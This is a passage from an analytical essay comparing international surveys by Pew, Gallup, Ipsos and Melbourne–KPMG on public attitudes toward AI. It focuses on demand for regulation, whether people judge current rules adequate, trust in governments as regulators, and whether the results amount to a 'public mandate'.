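Kenya is the clearest example. In 2021, 57% of Kenyans expected harm from AI, compared with 34% of Americans. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found that 31% of Kenyans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. Neither survey relied on volunteers in either country, so online panels can't explain the reversal. It must come mainly from changes in opinion over the four years between the surveys or from the different question. No survey has repeated the 2021 wording, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

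Pew and Ipsos at least both find that Americans are pessimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans think AI's effect on society today is negative, 10% think it is positive, and a majority think it is mixed. In the 2026 AI Monitor, Americans are also more pessimistic than people in most other countries surveyed about AI's effects on disinformation and jobs.

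### Newer results from Gallup and Pew

Gallup now has results that look more like Gillespie's. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, and that worry is high in the West. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

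Even within this survey, answers depend on the question. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, most adults who are aware of AI think it will improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expect it to be good for their country. That fits the idea that the 2021 question, which asked about the country, drew gloomier answers than a more personal one would have.

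Results also depend on what a survey asks about. Pew published its own survey of 37 countries five days before Gallup's release, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Gallup could therefore report optimism in the same month that Pew reported pessimism, and both could be right.

Gallup's daily-life figures also leave out adults who are unaware of AI. Lau and Nugroho explain that awareness varies so much between countries that a question people find easy in one can confuse people in another, which is a good reason not to ask everybody. In the United States, where 5% had heard nothing about AI when Pew asked in 2025, the exclusion makes little difference. In Kenya, where 49% had heard nothing, it could remove nearly half of adults, and a majority of those who remain may be only a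 quarter of all adults.

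## Demand for regulation and trust in regulators

Knowledge of AI matters even more when pollsters ask about regulation. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Most of them still gave an opinion on whether the rules are good enough.

News stories and summaries often merge three questions: whether AI needs regulation, whether the current rules are adequate, and whether people trust a government to regulate it. Germany and India, for example, each score high on one and low on another.

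### Whether AI needs regulation

Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed with a single statement, that regulation of AI "is needed". They adapted the wording to whichever of the four subjects each respondent had been assigned. Across the 47 countries, 70% agreed at least somewhat, 17% thought regulation was not needed and 13% were unsure. Agreement was highest in Finland, at 86%, and lowest in India, the only country below half, at 48%. The next lowest was the United Arab Emirates, at 57%.

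In both 2022 and 2024, 71% of people in the 17 countries with trend data thought AI regulation was needed, although the share worried about AI rose by 13 points over that period.

Gillespie's team cites several other surveys as consistent with its findings, including a Eurobarometer poll on AI at work and a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed the latest wave of the British survey in *BSA 42*, a chapter in the British Social Attitudes series. Respondents saw a list of eight measures and picked any that would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations that prohibit some uses and guide the rest were picked by 72%, up from 62% in 2023. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, about 80% of people in the UK agreed that regulation is needed.

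A habit of agreeing can't have produced the British result, because respondents weren't asked to agree or disagree with a statement. Majorities on both the left (76%) and the right (70%) chose laws. Smaller majorities, 58% on the left and 55% on the right, chose approval by a government regulator.

In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, the Miami Herald reported in 2026. This is stronger evidence of demand for new rules than the 70% figure, because someone who is happy with the present rules can agree that AI needs regulation but would be unlikely to say the government has done too little.

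In Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor, 79% of people across 30 countries expected companies to disclose when their products and services use AI, according to Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*. India was again below average, at 67%.

India's 48% on the need for regulation may be too low. For the 17 trend countries, Gillespie's team prints average scores of 2.5 and 2.6 out of 7 beside the two 71% figures. If 7 meant strong agreement, 71% agreement would produce an average of at least 3.8, so a low score must mean support for regulation. Perhaps respondents saw a statement that regulation is *not* needed, and the team reversed the answers for its chart. In that case, anyone who agrees with statements out of habit would count as an opponent of regulation. This is likely to matter in India, where majorities agreed both that the present rules are adequate and that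 there is already too much regulation.

The Indian answers are also somewhat inconsistent. At least 60% of people in every country, India included, agreed that international laws should regulate AI, so at least 12% of the Indian sample wanted international regulation without agreeing that regulation is needed.

### What an opinion on present rules means

The team measured the perceived adequacy of AI regulation by averaging answers to four statements: that AI is adequately regulated, that the law helps make its use safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. Across all countries, 43% agreed, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral.

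Gillespie's team reports that a majority of 57% "disagree or are unsure" that the rules are adequate. That is accurate, but slightly more people call the rules adequate than inadequate. In advanced economies, more people disagree (about 43% on average) than agree (37%). In emerging economies 55% agree, mostly because of very high figures in India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

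Only 17% of respondents knew of any law or policy on AI, so at least 26% must have called the rules adequate without knowing of one. That is at least three-fifths of those who called them adequate. More than half of those who called the rules inadequate must also have done so without knowing of any.

The European Union's AI Act, which applies in all member states, entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. Gillespie's team found that people in countries under the Act were no more likely than those in other advanced economies to know of AI rules or to think them adequate. The team attributes this to timing, because the first obligations only began to apply in February 2025, just after fieldwork ended. Low awareness is probably just as important. The Czech Republic, an EU member, had the lowest awareness of all 47 countries, at 5%.

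If people aren't judging the law, they are probably reporting a general impression of whether AI is under control. Their answers correlate strongly with how much they trust AI (0.67). In the team's statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust is the belief that safeguards are adequate, combined with confidence in the organisations that use AI. The team concludes that effective regulation is important for raising trust and that governments should publicise it.

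The influence could also run the other way, since people who already trust AI may assume that somebody is regulating it. The team warns against inferring causes from these data. Part of the correlation may also come from the wording, because asking whether safeguards make someone "feel comfortable" with AI is close to asking whether they trust it. The 43% is a fair measure of how reassured people feel, but not of how good the laws are, since an excellent law could leave the figure unchanged if nobody heard about it.

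### Whom people trust to regulate

Pew asked people how much they trust various countries and the EU "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Poushter and colleagues report the medians across 25 countries.

| Regulator | A lot of trust or some | Not too much or none |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

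These answers largely reflect people's opinions of the governments themselves. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In most countries, supporters of the governing party are more likely than other people to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

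Trust in regulators also tends to be lower among people who are worried about AI, who have the most reason to want protection from it. In Greece, 16% of those who are mainly concerned about AI trust their country to regulate it, compared with 51% of those who are mainly excited.

Ipsos asks a similar question, and its average looks almost the same. In the Ipsos figures reported by Stanford HAI, 54% of people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. But Ipsos and Pew differ widely on some countries. Pew found that 44% of Americans trust their country to regulate AI, 13 points more than Ipsos found. In India the gap is 24 points, with 89% in Pew's survey and 65% in the Ipsos figure reported by Apeejay News.

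One likely reason is that Pew named the country and Ipsos named the government. People can have faith in India or America, including its courts and civil service, without much liking the current government. A later Pew survey supports this explanation. It asked Americans in February 2026 about their confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively, and 67% had little or none, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). That leaves at most 33% who had more confidence, which is close to the Ipsos figure of 31%. The distinction doesn't matter everywhere, since Indonesia's results are nearly identical in the two surveys (74% and 76%).

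The same change in wording makes it hard to tell whether American trust has fallen. In March 2025, 47% of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI, and 11 months later 67% lacked confidence in the government. Some of that difference may be a real decline, but the two questions are too different to show how much. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a change in which party doubts the government more, which fits the idea that people answer partly according to who is in power.

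### Germany and India

| Country | Regulation is needed (Melbourne–KPMG) | Present rules are adequate (Melbourne–KPMG) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | about 71% | 33% | 70% |
| India | 48% | 73% | 89% |
| United States | about 72% | 29% | 44% |

In one survey, 70% of German adults trust Germany to regulate AI effectively, while in another only a third think the present rules are adequate. If both surveys describe German adults correctly, at least 37% trust their country to regulate AI without calling its rules adequate, and at least 15% trust it while calling them inadequate.

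The two views are compatible because the adequacy question is about rules that exist now, while Pew's question is about whether Germany is capable of regulating well. The timing also makes the combination reasonable, because the AI Act had become law but was barely in operation, and 71% of Germans trust the EU to regulate AI too. Most German trust is also fairly mild, with 22% having "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI and 48% having "some".

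India has the largest share of people who call the rules adequate, the smallest share who say regulation is needed, and the highest trust in its own country to regulate AI of any country Pew surveyed. These answers would fit together if Indians think the government already has AI under control, because they would then have less reason to ask for more regulation.

However, the two surveys sampled very different groups of Indians. Only 46% of Pew's sample had heard of AI, so at least 43% of Indian adults must trust their country to regulate a technology that they hadn't heard of or couldn't answer a question about. Pew's interviewers gave them a short description of AI, but they can hardly have had AI policy in mind. Just 6% gave no opinion about India as a regulator, compared with 31% about the EU, which suggests that many people were expressing confidence in their country.

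Across the 23 countries that both surveys cover, the correlation between trust in one's country to regulate AI and satisfaction with its rules is only about 0.2, and slightly negative without India, so neither measure can stand in for the other. Canada and Australia have high trust and low satisfaction, while in Nigeria and Brazil more people call the rules adequate than trust their country to regulate.

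### Is there a "public mandate"?

Gillespie's team repeatedly describes its results as a "public mandate" for regulation. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) calls the mandate "strong" and adds that current rules fall short of what the public expects.

There is a reasonable case that the public wants AI regulated. In Gillespie's survey, majorities in 46 of 47 countries think regulation is needed. Support has held steady since 2022, and other surveys with different questions have found similar support. People also have reasons for wanting regulation, as 79% are concerned about harm from AI and 43% say they have experienced or seen some. Laws to stop the spread of AI-generated misinformation have the support of 88%.

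But a mandate usually means that voters chose one programme over another, knowing roughly what each involved. Survey respondents can agree that regulation is needed without weighing its drawbacks. The question doesn't specify the rules or mention higher prices, delays to useful products or the risk that companies will move elsewhere. Even the question on misinformation leaves out the obvious objection that such a law might also restrict legitimate speech.

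Respondents could support several of the possible regulators listed by Gillespie's team without choosing among them, so the results settle little about who should regulate AI. International law had the support of 76% of people, joint regulation by government and industry 71%, and national government or existing regulators 69%. But 65% also agreed that the industry that develops or uses AI should regulate it, compared with 64% who wanted a dedicated independent regulator. A technology company could therefore cite the same results as evidence of public support for self-regulation.

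KPMG's commercial interest doesn't seem to have shaped these answers. When the team asked which safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system, independent assurance, the one closest to KPMG's own business, came last at 74%, compared with 84% for laws and policies on responsible use. The word "mandate" overstates what the questions can support, regardless of who paid for them.

A better test would include a drawback of regulation. A pollster could ask half the sample whether AI systems that diagnose disease should need official approval, and tell the other half that approval would delay the systems by a year before asking the same question. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how firm the support is. None of the four survey series seems to have published a question like this about AI.

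The data indicate that few people object to AI regulation in principle, but they don't show which rules people would accept, how strict people want those rules to be, or who they think should be in charge. About two-thirds of Americans think their government has done too little to regulate AI, and about two-thirds have little or no confidence that it can do so effectively, so roughly a third or more must hold both views.
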